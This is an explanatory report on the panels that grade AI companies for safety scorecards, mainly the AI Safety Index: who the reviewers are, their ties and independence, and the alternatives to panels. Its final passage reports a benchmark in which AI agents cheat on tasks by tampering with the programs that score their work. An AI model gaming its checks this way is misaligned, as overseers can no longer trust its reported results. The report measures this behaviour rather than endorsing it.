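# Who grades AI companies on safety: the composition and independence of scorecard review panels

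## What a grading panel decides and what it can be independent of

A safety scorecard is a published comparison that grades or ranks AI companies on their safety practices, such as how they test new models for dangerous abilities or whether employees can report a problem without losing their jobs. The sponsor is the organisation that runs the scorecard, pays for it and picks the graders. Some sponsors do the scoring themselves, while others collect the evidence and give it to a review panel, a group of outside experts who read it and assign the grades.

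The best-known scorecard of the second sort is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) (the Index), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. FLI has published four editions since late 2024. It argues that competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, and hopes that visible, comparable grades will counter this through "reputational pressure". In the July 2026 edition, called Summer 2026, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+ and Mistral came last with an F. Seven reviewers gave the grades behind those results, using questions and evidence that FLI had prepared.

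### From indicator to grade

FLI starts by choosing indicators. An indicator is a single practice or fact on which FLI gathers evidence about each company, such as whether the company pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its models. The Summer 2026 edition had 37 indicators. FLI kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, one on how companies respond to serious safety incidents and one on military use of their systems. FLI sorts the indicators into six domains, and each company receives one grade per domain.

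| Domain | Indicators | One example | Highest and lowest grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Controlled trials of how far a model helps people to do harm | C+ to F |
| Current Harms | 9 | Detectable marks on AI-made text and images | B- to F |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Measurable thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | B- to F |
| Existential Safety | 4 | A published strategy against catastrophic risks | D+ to F |
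| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Whether staff feel safe reporting concerns | B to F |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publication of the standing instructions that a company gives its model | B+ to D- |

Next, FLI picks the companies. For Summer 2026 it began with a public leaderboard of model ability from April 2026, considered which companies were still investing heavily in new systems, and made sure North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one entry. It chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

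FLI's staff then gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public material such as the companies' own model documentation, research papers, test results and press reports. In April they had also emailed each company a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and their precautions when staff use a new model before its release. Five of the nine companies replied; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The panel relies largely on what the graded companies wrote about themselves, most of which FLI cannot verify and has to assume is true.

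The staff arrange this material into one grading sheet for each domain. Each sheet explains what each indicator covers and why FLI thinks it matters, then gives the findings for each company. It also summarises the relevant Chinese rules, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and three US state laws. FLI offers these summaries as context and tells reviewers not to use them as a marking scheme.

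The panel received the sheets on June 3. Its seven members, five of them professors, were volunteers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) assigned them domains that matched their expertise, so not everyone graded every domain. In each assigned domain, a reviewer gives every company a letter from A to F, with pluses and minuses, and can add reasons and advice. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts towards the letter, which FLI calls "discretionary weights", and do not grade indicators individually. FLI averages the letters into domain grades and the domain grades into an overall grade. It publishes the averages and unattributed extracts from the comments, but keeps each reviewer's own grades confidential. The previous edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025), used the same grading method with 35 indicators, eight companies and eight reviewers.

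### Where judgment enters

Every grading sheet ends with a scale that describes each letter grade in one line. The standards are absolute, so in principle all nine companies could earn an A, or all could fail. Parts of the scale are almost checkable. For example, under Risk Assessment, a company with no external review of its safety testing should get a D or lower.

Grading the Existential Safety domain, by contrast, requires a forecast. The domain concerns future systems that could match or exceed human abilities, and to award a B, a reviewer must judge that a company has "technical pathways likely to prevent catastrophic risks". The sheet supplies facts that bear on this forecast but don't settle it. For example, it lists the number of publications from each company since 2023 on safety research relevant to extreme risks: 46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI and none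 for four of the others. Some of that research is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. One reviewer argued that interpretability cannot serve as a company's main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". A reviewer with more confidence in the method could read the same 46 papers, make no factual errors, and grade Anthropic above the D+ it received.

Weighting leaves reviewers just as much room for judgment. The Current Harms sheet reports results from four collections of safety tests. Google DeepMind's model and xAI's model have identical averages on three of them (0.87, 0.77 and 0.57 out of 1), and xAI's model did better on the fourth. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C and xAI an F. Five more indicators feed into that domain, and the published comments on xAI focus on reports that people had used its Grok model to mass-produce sexual abuse images of children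 and to "nudify" real people. No rule required reviewers to give these reports more weight than the test scores, though many readers would agree that they should. A reviewer who relied mainly on the tests would have given the two companies similar grades.

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral disclose almost nothing about how they treat whistleblowers. According to the Future of Life Institute, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies either. The sheets leave each reviewer to decide whether silence is a bad sign or only an absence of evidence. All three companies received an F for governance.

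*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a checklist scored by rule. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, such as the amount of computing power used in a model's final training run. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on which practices satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. The research team did the scoring itself, giving IBM 95 out of 100 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

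Two careful people applying those notes should agree on most indicators, so replacing one scorer with another should change little. Somebody still had to pick the 100 questions, and somebody has to decide when an answer is too vague, but much of the judgment is made in writing before the scoring starts, where a company or a critic can dispute it. The drawback is a narrower subject. Wan and colleagues measure disclosure, so a company could in principle do well by fully describing mediocre practices. FLI assesses whether the practices are good enough, which is much harder to turn into a rule.

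The Future of Life Institute writes in its list of limitations that "panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments". It also acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the indicators as they see fit and keeping the grades consistent. The panel has seven reviewers, and not all of them grade every domain, so one appointment can affect the grades a good deal.

### Independent of what?

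FLI calls its panel independent and says it chose the members for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". The two claims, independence and no conflicts of interest, are separate because a reviewer can be independent of the graded companies, the sponsor, or any prior position on the question, and can have any one of these kinds of independence without the other two.

Three invented reviewers illustrate different meanings of "independent". Ana is an advocate, someone whose main work is campaigning for particular AI policies. She has called for years for a halt to building larger models, and the sponsor funds her campaign, but she has never had any tie to an AI company. Ben has never dealt with the sponsor, but he owns shares in a graded company and writes newspaper columns that dismiss talk of AI catastrophe. Carla, a former airline inspector who now works on AI, has no settled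 opinion about how dangerous it is, but her research group depends on grants from the sponsor and one of the graded companies. Ana is independent only of the companies, Ben only of the sponsor, and Carla only of a prior position. A sponsor could truthfully call any of them independent, but a reader who had another meaning in mind could be misled.

**Independence from the graded companies** is the meaning that formal rules cover best. A conflict of interest threatens this independence. It is a tie, usually of money or employment, that gives a reviewer something to gain or lose from a grade. The US National Academies define a conflict as circumstances that create "a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For a reviewer, the primary interest is an accurate grade, and the secondary one might be a consulting fee, shares or a grant. A risk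 is enough, so Ben has a conflict even if he grades his own company fairly, since nobody else can check that he did. These rules concentrate on money, mainly because it is easier to see and count than friendship or ambition.

The conflict-of-interest policy of the IPCC (2024), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, covers only current interests. These include a pending job application but not the possibility of applying someday. Under this policy, a person who used to work for an AI company and has kept no shares or other ties to it has no conflict, even if they still feel loyalty or resentment toward the company.

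The usual tools for handling conflicts of interest are declaration and recusal. A declaration of interests is a reviewer's written list of relevant funding, posts, shares and other ties. The IPCC's form covers employment, research funding, investments and other ties, including seats on the boards of advocacy groups. According to the form, answering "yes" to a question does not necessarily mean that a person has a conflict, since the purpose is to let someone else decide whether they do. Recusal means that a reviewer steps aside from grading a company or a domain because of a tie.

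A scorecard that does its own grading needs these tools too, as the transparency index shows. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google, one of the companies it grades, in October 2025. A note on the paper's first page discloses the move and states that the team had finalised all scores by then, that Klyman had no part in the project afterwards, and that a co-author reviewed his contributions.

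Recusal works less well for a reviewer with a tie to one company when the panel ranks companies against each other. If Ben recuses himself from grading the company whose shares he owns, he still grades its rivals, and giving them low marks helps his company's place in the ranking.

**Independence from the sponsor** means that a reviewer does not rely on the sponsor for income, funding or position, and could give a grade the sponsor dislikes without losing anything. The Index's reviewers are volunteers, which is some evidence of independence, but a grant or a shared project can influence a reviewer as much as a fee. This independence is also limited, because even a reviewer who does not depend on FLI works from indicators and evidence that FLI selected.

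**Independence from a prior position**, meaning a view on AI risk that a reviewer held publicly before grading, is the hardest of the three to find among experts. People who have studied the subject for years have usually reached some conclusions about it, and someone who has none may know too little to grade. Scientific bodies therefore treat views and conflicts of interest separately. The IPCC calls a strongly held view "bias" and specifies that a view held sincerely, without personal gain at stake, is not a conflict of interest. It addresses bias by selecting author teams with a balance of perspectives. The IAP, an international network of science academies, notes that a panel may need someone with a particular view to balance another strong view.

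Recusal does little to address a reviewer's general views about AI safety. A reviewer who thinks that every company on the list is reckless, or that the concern about safety is overblown, would have to step aside from grading all nine. Balancing the panel also has limits, because it can offset opinions across the group but doesn't make any reviewer less opinionated, and somebody has to decide which opinions to include and in what proportion.

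Critics of a panel do not always specify which kind of independence they doubt. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a news report on the July grades, includes a caveat that FLI "has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk" and that several panelists share significant concerns about advanced AI. The first part is about the sponsor's position and the second is about the reviewers' existing views. Neither is about a reviewer's financial stake in a grade, so declarations of no financial interest would not address either point.

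## Who has graded AI companies for the AI Safety Index

Eleven people have graded companies for the Index. They have filled 28 seats on four panels, and four of them have sat on all four panels. The table shows when each reviewer graded and the post that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) put first in their biography. In early December 2026, FLI still listed the July edition as its latest.

| Reviewer | Main post when grading | Type of post | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
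|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Assistant professor, University of Montreal | University | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Tegan Maharaj | Assistant professor, HEC Montréal | University | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Sneha Revanur | President, Encode | Advocacy group | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | University | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Jessica Newman | Director, AI Security Initiative, Berkeley | Policy institute | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
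| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistant professor, MIT | University | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Sharon Li | Associate professor, University of Wisconsin-Madison | University | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Yi Zeng | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), then Renmin University of China (2026) | Government-linked body, then university | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal | University | ✓ | – | – | – |
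| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University | University | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Robert Trager | Director, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Policy institute | – | – | – | ✓ |
| **Number of reviewers** | | | **7** | **6** | **8** | **7** |

The July 2025 panel had six members, although the Guardian wrote of five. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) refers to "our six-member panel" in its full report. Its two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), and its press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), list the same six names.

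But those six may not have given every grade. According to Hardin, the July 2025 report includes safety-framework grades from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' published plans for managing risk. FLI's description of its method mentions only the panel's grades, so it is unclear whether SaferAI's grades replaced the panel's in the Safety Frameworks domain or were used to help decide them. In the next edition, FLI kept SaferAI's indicators but left "all scoring" to its own reviewers.

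### Who stayed and who left

Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell filled 16 of the 28 seats and at least half of every panel. Keeping the same graders makes the editions easier to compare, because a company's grade is less likely to fall merely because a strict reviewer replaced a lenient one. But it also makes a repeated result weaker confirmation than it would be if different reviewers had reached it. Anthropic's overall scores in the last three editions were 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 on a scale that goes up to 4.3, and many of the same people graded it each time.

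The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not disclose which reviewers grade which domains, so the four regulars' influence on any one domain is unknown. In December 2025, FLI required grades from at least three of the panel's eight reviewers before it would calculate a domain score. A domain with only three graders could therefore have had three regulars or none.

Four people have left the panel, and FLI has explained two of the departures. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science, stepped back before the July 2025 edition because of other professional commitments, and Hadfield-Menell replaced him. FLI said Kasirzadeh had to "pause her contribution" to that edition because of a family emergency. She was not on either of the later panels, and FLI did not mention her absence in its reports on those editions.

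Newman and Hadfield-Menell graded in December 2025 but not in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute described the 2026 panel as "largely unchanged" and thanked Trager for joining. It did not explain the two graders' absence or say whether Trager had replaced anyone.

### Main posts and second roles

Classified by main post, university academics filled 19 of the 28 seats, and assistant professors held 11 of those 19. Policy institutes had one seat in every edition, held three times by Newman and once by Trager. Advocacy groups also had one seat in every edition, always held by Revanur of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Zeng held the remaining seat in December 2025, when his main post was at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body.

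People who worked at a university held 23 seats, not only the 19 already counted, because Newman's initiative is part of Berkeley and Trager's is part of Oxford. Only Revanur, and Zeng in his first edition, came from elsewhere.

Several reviewers also have a second role that a count of main posts misses. The clearest case is Krueger, an assistant professor who also founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute mentions Evitable in its 2026 biography of him, and a year earlier it listed "outreach, governance and advocacy" among his ways of reducing the risk of human extinction. By main post, the July 2026 panel has one advocate and five professors, but both the advocate and Krueger run campaigning organisations.

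Zeng's case shows another weakness of sorting by main post. Between the two editions he worked on, he moved from the Chinese Academy of Sciences to Renmin University, which shifts him from the government-linked column to the university one. In both years he was also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and director of a Beijing AI safety laboratory. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute also listed him as a member of a Chinese national committee on AI governance. It left this out of his 2026 biography without indicating whether he had stepped down.

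Trager is also international governance lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Russell directs two research centres at Berkeley, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on keeping AI systems safe and beneficial. These second roles are closer to the reviewers' main jobs than Krueger's or Zeng's are, and they add less to what the main jobs already show about the panel.

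### Berkeley, Montreal and beyond

Two research communities have supplied much of the panel. Russell and Newman, whose main posts are at Berkeley, held seven seats between them. Krueger was also an affiliate of Russell's centre in the first three editions, and counting his three seats brings Berkeley's total to ten.

The other community is Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Its members held eight seats: Krueger four, Maharaj three and Bengio one. The total is nine if Maharaj already belonged to Mila in December 2024, when her Future of Life Institute biography did not mention it. Krueger is in both the Berkeley and Mila totals. Counting each reviewer only once per edition, people affiliated with Berkeley or Mila held 15 seats, or 16 if Maharaj's December 2024 seat is included. They made up four of six reviewers in July 2025 and three of seven in July 2026.

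FLI averages the reviewers' letter grades. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes less well when reviewers have learned from the same colleagues and tend to err in the same direction. By the standard formula, *n* reviewers whose errors have a correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For illustration, if *r* were 0.3, a panel of seven would be equivalent to 2.5 independent reviewers.

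Nobody outside FLI can calculate the real figure, because the individual grades are confidential. Even with the grades, it would be hard to tell shared error from agreement based on good evidence. Shared affiliation is also a crude measure of influence. Two members of a large institute may write papers together or hardly know each other, and researchers on different continents can hold nearly identical views.

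In the first two editions, every reviewer's main post was in the United States or Canada. Two of the seven companies in the July 2025 edition were Chinese, and both failed. The Future of Life Institute conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower their scores. For example, the method rewarded companies for regulating themselves, which matters less in China because the government already has rules for generative AI. The institute also warned that language barriers might affect how it assessed non-English material.

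Zeng joined for the next edition, in which three of the eight companies were Chinese. He was the first reviewer from an Asian institution and had worked on AI ethics and governance in expert groups at the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. For the same edition, the Future of Life Institute added summaries of Chinese regulation to all reviewers' grading sheets. Because both changes came at once, readers could not tell how much Zeng had contributed to any better grade for a Chinese company. Li, who also joined for that edition, works on the technical side of reliable AI, including how systems behave outside the laboratory.

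Trager was the first reviewer whose main post was in Europe. He works on international governance, diplomacy and institutional design. The Future of Life Institute brought him in for the first edition to grade Mistral, a French company, and to examine military use of AI. It is not public whether he graded the domain that covers military use.

Newman was no longer on the panel for that edition. The Future of Life Institute had described her as an expert in an OECD group on AI risk and accountability, and as a contributor to American and European work on AI standards. The 2026 panel was therefore stronger on relations between states and probably weaker on the details of technical standards. It was also less North American, with five of its seven members in the United States or Canada, compared with seven of eight in the previous edition.

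### Links to the graded companies

FLI's biographies mention two links between reviewers and the AI industry. One is that Kasirzadeh was a visiting faculty researcher at Google before her post at Carnegie Mellon. Google owns Google DeepMind, one of the companies the Index grades. FLI did not say when the visit took place, how long it lasted or whether Google paid her. The visit would not be a conflict under the IPCC's policy if it was over and had left no continuing payments or projects.

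The other link, Trager's, is vaguer but current. The Future of Life Institute writes in his biography that he "regularly advises government and industry leaders", but it names no companies and does not mention payment. The phrase could cover anything from unpaid conversations with firms outside the Index to a paid contract with a company he grades. These would call for very different responses from a sponsor, and readers can't tell from the biography what his advising involves.

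The biographies contain little about research funding. Hadfield-Menell has a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and Li has a Sloan fellowship and an award from the US National Science Foundation. None of these funders is a graded company. FLI does not list other funding for these two reviewers' research groups, or any funding for most of the other reviewers.

FLI has not presented any reviewer as a current or former employee of a graded company, unless one counts Kasirzadeh's visit. Some reviewers may still have worked for one, since FLI's biographies are introductions of a paragraph at most and leave out even prominent roles. For example, Krueger was a founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, but only his 2026 biography mentions this, and it drops his earlier affiliation with Berkeley. The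 biographies could also leave out a summer internship, a first job at an AI company or a corporate gift to a laboratory. To rule these out, a reader would need each reviewer's full CV and a declaration of interests.

Some reviewers also have ties to public bodies whose work FLI uses as evidence or as a standard. Krueger was on the review panel for the July 2025 edition, which included results from a UK AI Security Institute challenge that tested how well AI agents withstand attacks. FLI dropped that indicator in the next edition because it could not repeat the test on newer models. In December 2025, FLI began recording whether companies had signed the European Union's code of practice. It described Newman as a contributor to the meetings on that code.

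Ties like these give a reviewer no financial stake in a company's grade, and they often come with knowledge that a panel needs. But they could lead a reviewer to give more weight than another expert would to a test from a former workplace, or to a signature on a code that the reviewer had helped to discuss. FLI does not publish who graded which domain, so readers can't tell whether Krueger or Newman graded that evidence.

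### Who has been missing

The published biographies include no former lab staff and no reviewer whose main post has been at a regulator, an auditing firm or an insurer. FLI has also not presented anyone as a practising lawyer or doctor, or as a safety inspector from an older industry such as aviation or nuclear power.

Some of these gaps correspond to particular parts of the Index. Reviewers who grade Governance & Accountability must judge the quality of whistleblowing policies and whether a company's legal structure really puts safety before profit, which are partly questions of employment and corporate law. In 2026, reviewers of Current Harms also had to consider how companies responded to serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that AI-associated psychosis, self-harm and wrongful deaths go well beyond what its benchmarks can capture, and that the panel cannot cover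 every relevant field.

Outside groups that help FLI with its evidence provide some of the expertise the panel lacks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people in the industry who want to report risks, helped with the research on whistleblowing policies. SaferAI supplied indicators and evidence on safety frameworks, and the website AI Lab Watch supplied a list of companies' safety research. These groups can influence the grades by choosing what to collect, but their staff are not on the panel, and FLI does not publish their biographies as it does for the reviewers.

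Every reviewer's main post has been in the United States, Canada, China or the United Kingdom. None has been in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the European Union, even though the grading sheets refer to the EU's code of practice and the 2026 edition graded a French company.

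## Choosing between academics, former lab staff, advocates and in-house graders

The sponsor of a scorecard can use its own staff as graders or invite outsiders. Most outsiders who know enough about AI safety are academics, former AI lab employees, or advocates. In each group, the experience that gives people their knowledge often may also bias them. Former employees know most about the company they used to work for, which is the one they are least fit to grade. Advocates know most about the laws they have campaigned for. Choosing one group over another doesn't solve this problem, so a sponsor should avoid leaving any domain of the scorecard to a single group.

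The Index has relied mainly on academics. Each panel has had one full-time advocate, and no panelist has been presented as former lab staff. Other scorecards use in-house graders, and one relies on automated tests.

### Academics

Academics who study AI safety know the technical literature, so they can judge whether a company's test for a dangerous ability measures that ability. They also have credibility with journalists and officials, which a little-known campaigner may lack. Tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only for serious reasons, protects professors who annoy powerful companies. But two of the five professors on the July 2026 panel were assistant professors, who usually don't have tenure yet.

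AI research needs money, computing power and access to models, and the graded companies have all of these. A professor may have a research grant from a lab, a visiting post there, or free credits for using its models. Professors can easily overlook the credits when filling in a form that asks about income.

Such a tie could make a reviewer lenient towards one company in every domain, but it matters most in Existential Safety, where one of the Future of Life Institute's four indicators is a company's support for outside safety research. A professor whose group depends on a company's credits would be grading that company's support for researchers like themselves. The same professor may also know better than anyone else on the panel whether the credits come with conditions. Because reviewers give one grade for the whole domain, they can't recuse themselves from that indicator alone.

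Conflicts of interest from possible future jobs are harder to manage than those from current grants. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge to audit an AI company, and that those who do often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. A professor may also hope to place students at a lab. Under the IPCC's policy, neither the hope of getting a job nor the hope of placing students would count as a conflict until somebody applied for a job.

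Some ties belong to an institution and would not appear on a reviewer's own CV. The Index reviewer Robert Trager, for example, has a second role at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's *Conflict of interest*, an undated page that may no longer be current, lists a DeepMind employee as chair of the centre's advisory board. GovAI asks people with moderate or strong conflicts to recuse themselves from decisions, and asks those with strong conflicts not to offer an opinion either. The chair's job is a reason for a sponsor to ask reviewers about their institutions' ties as well as their own, though it is not evidence about how Trager grades.

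### Former lab staff

People who have worked at an AI company may know which safety rules staff follow under deadline pressure and what happens to colleagues who object. A panel that relies on published documents badly needs this knowledge. For example, the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a model's release without the agreement of senior executives, which a former employee might know.

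Shares are the most obvious problem with former lab staff, because labs often pay staff partly in shares, which they may keep after they leave. Anthropic, itself a graded company, writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. A scorecard ranks companies against each other, so its sponsor needs a broader rule that excludes anyone with shares in any company on the list.

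A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement may know that a company's public account is wrong but be unable to tell the panel why. They can lower the grade without explanation, so that nobody can check their reasoning, or ignore what they know, which defeats the purpose of inviting them. A non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, has a more predictable effect, because the reviewer can freely praise a former employer but takes a legal risk by criticising it. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing such an agreement, so the risk is real. Keeping individual grades confidential may help, depending on how the agreement defines criticism.

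Former lab staff who resigned in protest may grade their old company too harshly, and those who left on good terms may be too kind. Even a fair former employee knows one company from the inside and its rivals only from what they publish. That makes comparison difficult, because the reviewer may know about promises their old company broke but not about similar failures elsewhere. Inside knowledge also goes out of date, especially in an industry that changes month by month.

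Professional evaluators, who test AI systems or review companies' safety practices, have already faced some of these objections. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects to a "revolving door" between the industry and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations. One example in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is Guidelight, whose chief executive once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. A past job alone is weak evidence of bias, since people also leave companies because they disagree with them. The more useful criticism, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), is that the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. A sponsor that used the standard to screen former lab staff would have to add questions about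 all three.

#### AVERI and money from lab employees

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that studies what outside audits of AI companies should cover and tries to increase demand for them. Its co-founder, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there. AVERI does not produce a scorecard, and Brundage told Kahn that it was not interested in conducting audits itself, although the launch announcement mentions plans for pilot projects.

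AVERI's funding rules are still useful to a sponsor. It accepts API credits, which pay for software access to a company's models, but takes no cash from frontier model developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), an interview summary. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists offers of credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. He says that no donor provides a majority of the funding and that donors include several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

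The ban on company cash does not cover those employees' gifts. Brundage told Kahn that such donors "would love to see more accountability", which is plausible, but their wealth may also depend on the value of an AI company. These gifts can be a large source of money for a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, such as Transluce. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its 2025 revenue and donations from Anthropic employees 32%. Transluce received nothing from AI developers as organisations, so a form that covered only company money would have left out that 38% of its revenue.

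| Organisation | What it does | Position on money from AI companies or their staff |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Runs the Index | Refuses donations from Big Tech and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence |
| AVERI | Develops and promotes standards for audits | No cash from frontier developers, but accepts credits and gifts from their non-executive staff |
| Transluce | Evaluates AI systems | Allows company and staff money, and publishes the share of revenue from each |
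| FAR.AI | Researches AI safety | Limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of the total |

FAR.AI sets out its funding limit in *We are committed to transparency*. A percentage cap is easy to check, but its effect depends on how much of the capped income other sources could replace. Losing a tenth of its revenue could still force an organisation to cut several jobs.

#### Other ways to get inside knowledge

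A sponsor can use former lab staff without giving them a vote on grades. They could help write the questions sent to companies, or point out where a published policy is vague about who decides. All reviewers would then have better evidence, and former staff who hold shares in a lab or a grudge against it would not be grading it.

Outside evaluators may also supply some of what former employees know. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. It also said that METR would publish its risk assessments, which a panel could use as evidence. But the company still decides who gets access, and Bak-Coleman warns that the prospect of future access can influence a current evaluation.

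Reviewers without paid ties to the companies they grade may soon be harder to find. AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Those five companies account for five of the nine developers in the July 2026 Index, and experts who audit them will have a paid tie to a graded company.

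Appointing professional evaluators to a panel would not end arguments about neutrality either. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

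### Advocates

Advocates know which laws legislators have proposed and what companies have done to support or block them. Those who work with affected people may also know about harms that haven't appeared in research papers. The Index needs this knowledge to grade how companies respond to serious incidents, such as the deaths that families have linked to chatbots in lawsuits against AI companies.

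Advocates may be biased because they campaign on the questions they would grade. In the Information Sharing domain, the Future of Life Institute records how companies engage with proposals for AI safety regulation. An advocate who has spent a year promoting a bill may have to grade a company that spent the same year opposing it. The advocate knows the record in detail, perhaps better than any professor, but the dispute could lead them to give the company a lower grade in this domain, or in another where they have come to distrust everything the company promises.

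Advocates for stricter laws may also have an indirect interest in low grades, because a report that gives several companies failing grades helps them campaign and raise money. Disclosing payments from AI companies would not reveal this interest. Advocates who oppose regulation would have the opposite interest, since good grades would suggest that companies can manage risks without new laws.

However, an advocate's position is usually public, so readers can take it into account, which they can't do with a professor's undeclared credits. Leaving out professional advocates also would not remove advocacy from a panel, since academics campaign too, as the Index reviewer David Krueger does. The strongest reason to include an advocate is that somebody should speak for the people AI systems affect. That is also a reason to choose one with real links to those people, and to have someone without a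 stake in the same bills grade the domain as well.

### In-house graders

Graders on the sponsor's staff depend on it for their income, so they have little independence, but they do have time for the work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risk on 65 criteria. They worked for SaferAI, the non-profit that supplied evidence and indicators to the Index. One researcher initially scored three of the four areas and a second scored the fourth. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained.

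That makes 780 separate scores. For each one, Stelling and colleagues published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in total. Seven busy volunteers could hardly write that much. A company that disputes a score can look up the passage behind it, whereas readers of the Index see only averages and unattributed comments. Publishing the reasoning partly makes up for the graders' dependence on their employer, because outsiders can check the work without trusting the graders.

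It can't remove the influence of the criteria, though. SaferAI based them on a risk-management proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the ratings. SaferAI also set the weights and helped one of the companies, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, write the plan that SaferAI then graded. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and ahead of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%).

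Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's help to G42 in footnotes, and describe no special arrangement for G42 in their account of the scoring process. SaferAI's advice may simply have made the plan better, so the result doesn't have to involve favouritism. The advice may also have brought the plan closer to what SaferAI looks for, and so raised the score by more than it improved safety. Using an outside scorer for G42 would have been a simple precaution, although the scorer would still have had to use SaferAI's criteria.

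AI Lab Watch is the project of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. A single grader can apply the same standard to every company, and readers know whose judgment they are getting. But he has no colleagues to offset his mistakes, and the sponsor and the reviewer are the same person. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch covers a much wider range of practices than their own ratings and ranks some companies differently.

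The latest edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, from 2025, was graded in-house by the academics who run it. They were not fully separate from the industry, since one of them, Kevin Klyman, moved to Google. A note discloses his move, which is a good example for other in-house teams to follow.

### Automated tests with no panel

A sponsor can also replace graders with tests that software runs and scores. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. Its researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. At launch the tracker had 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in companies' training data.

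*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The benchmark uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal called the tracker "independent".

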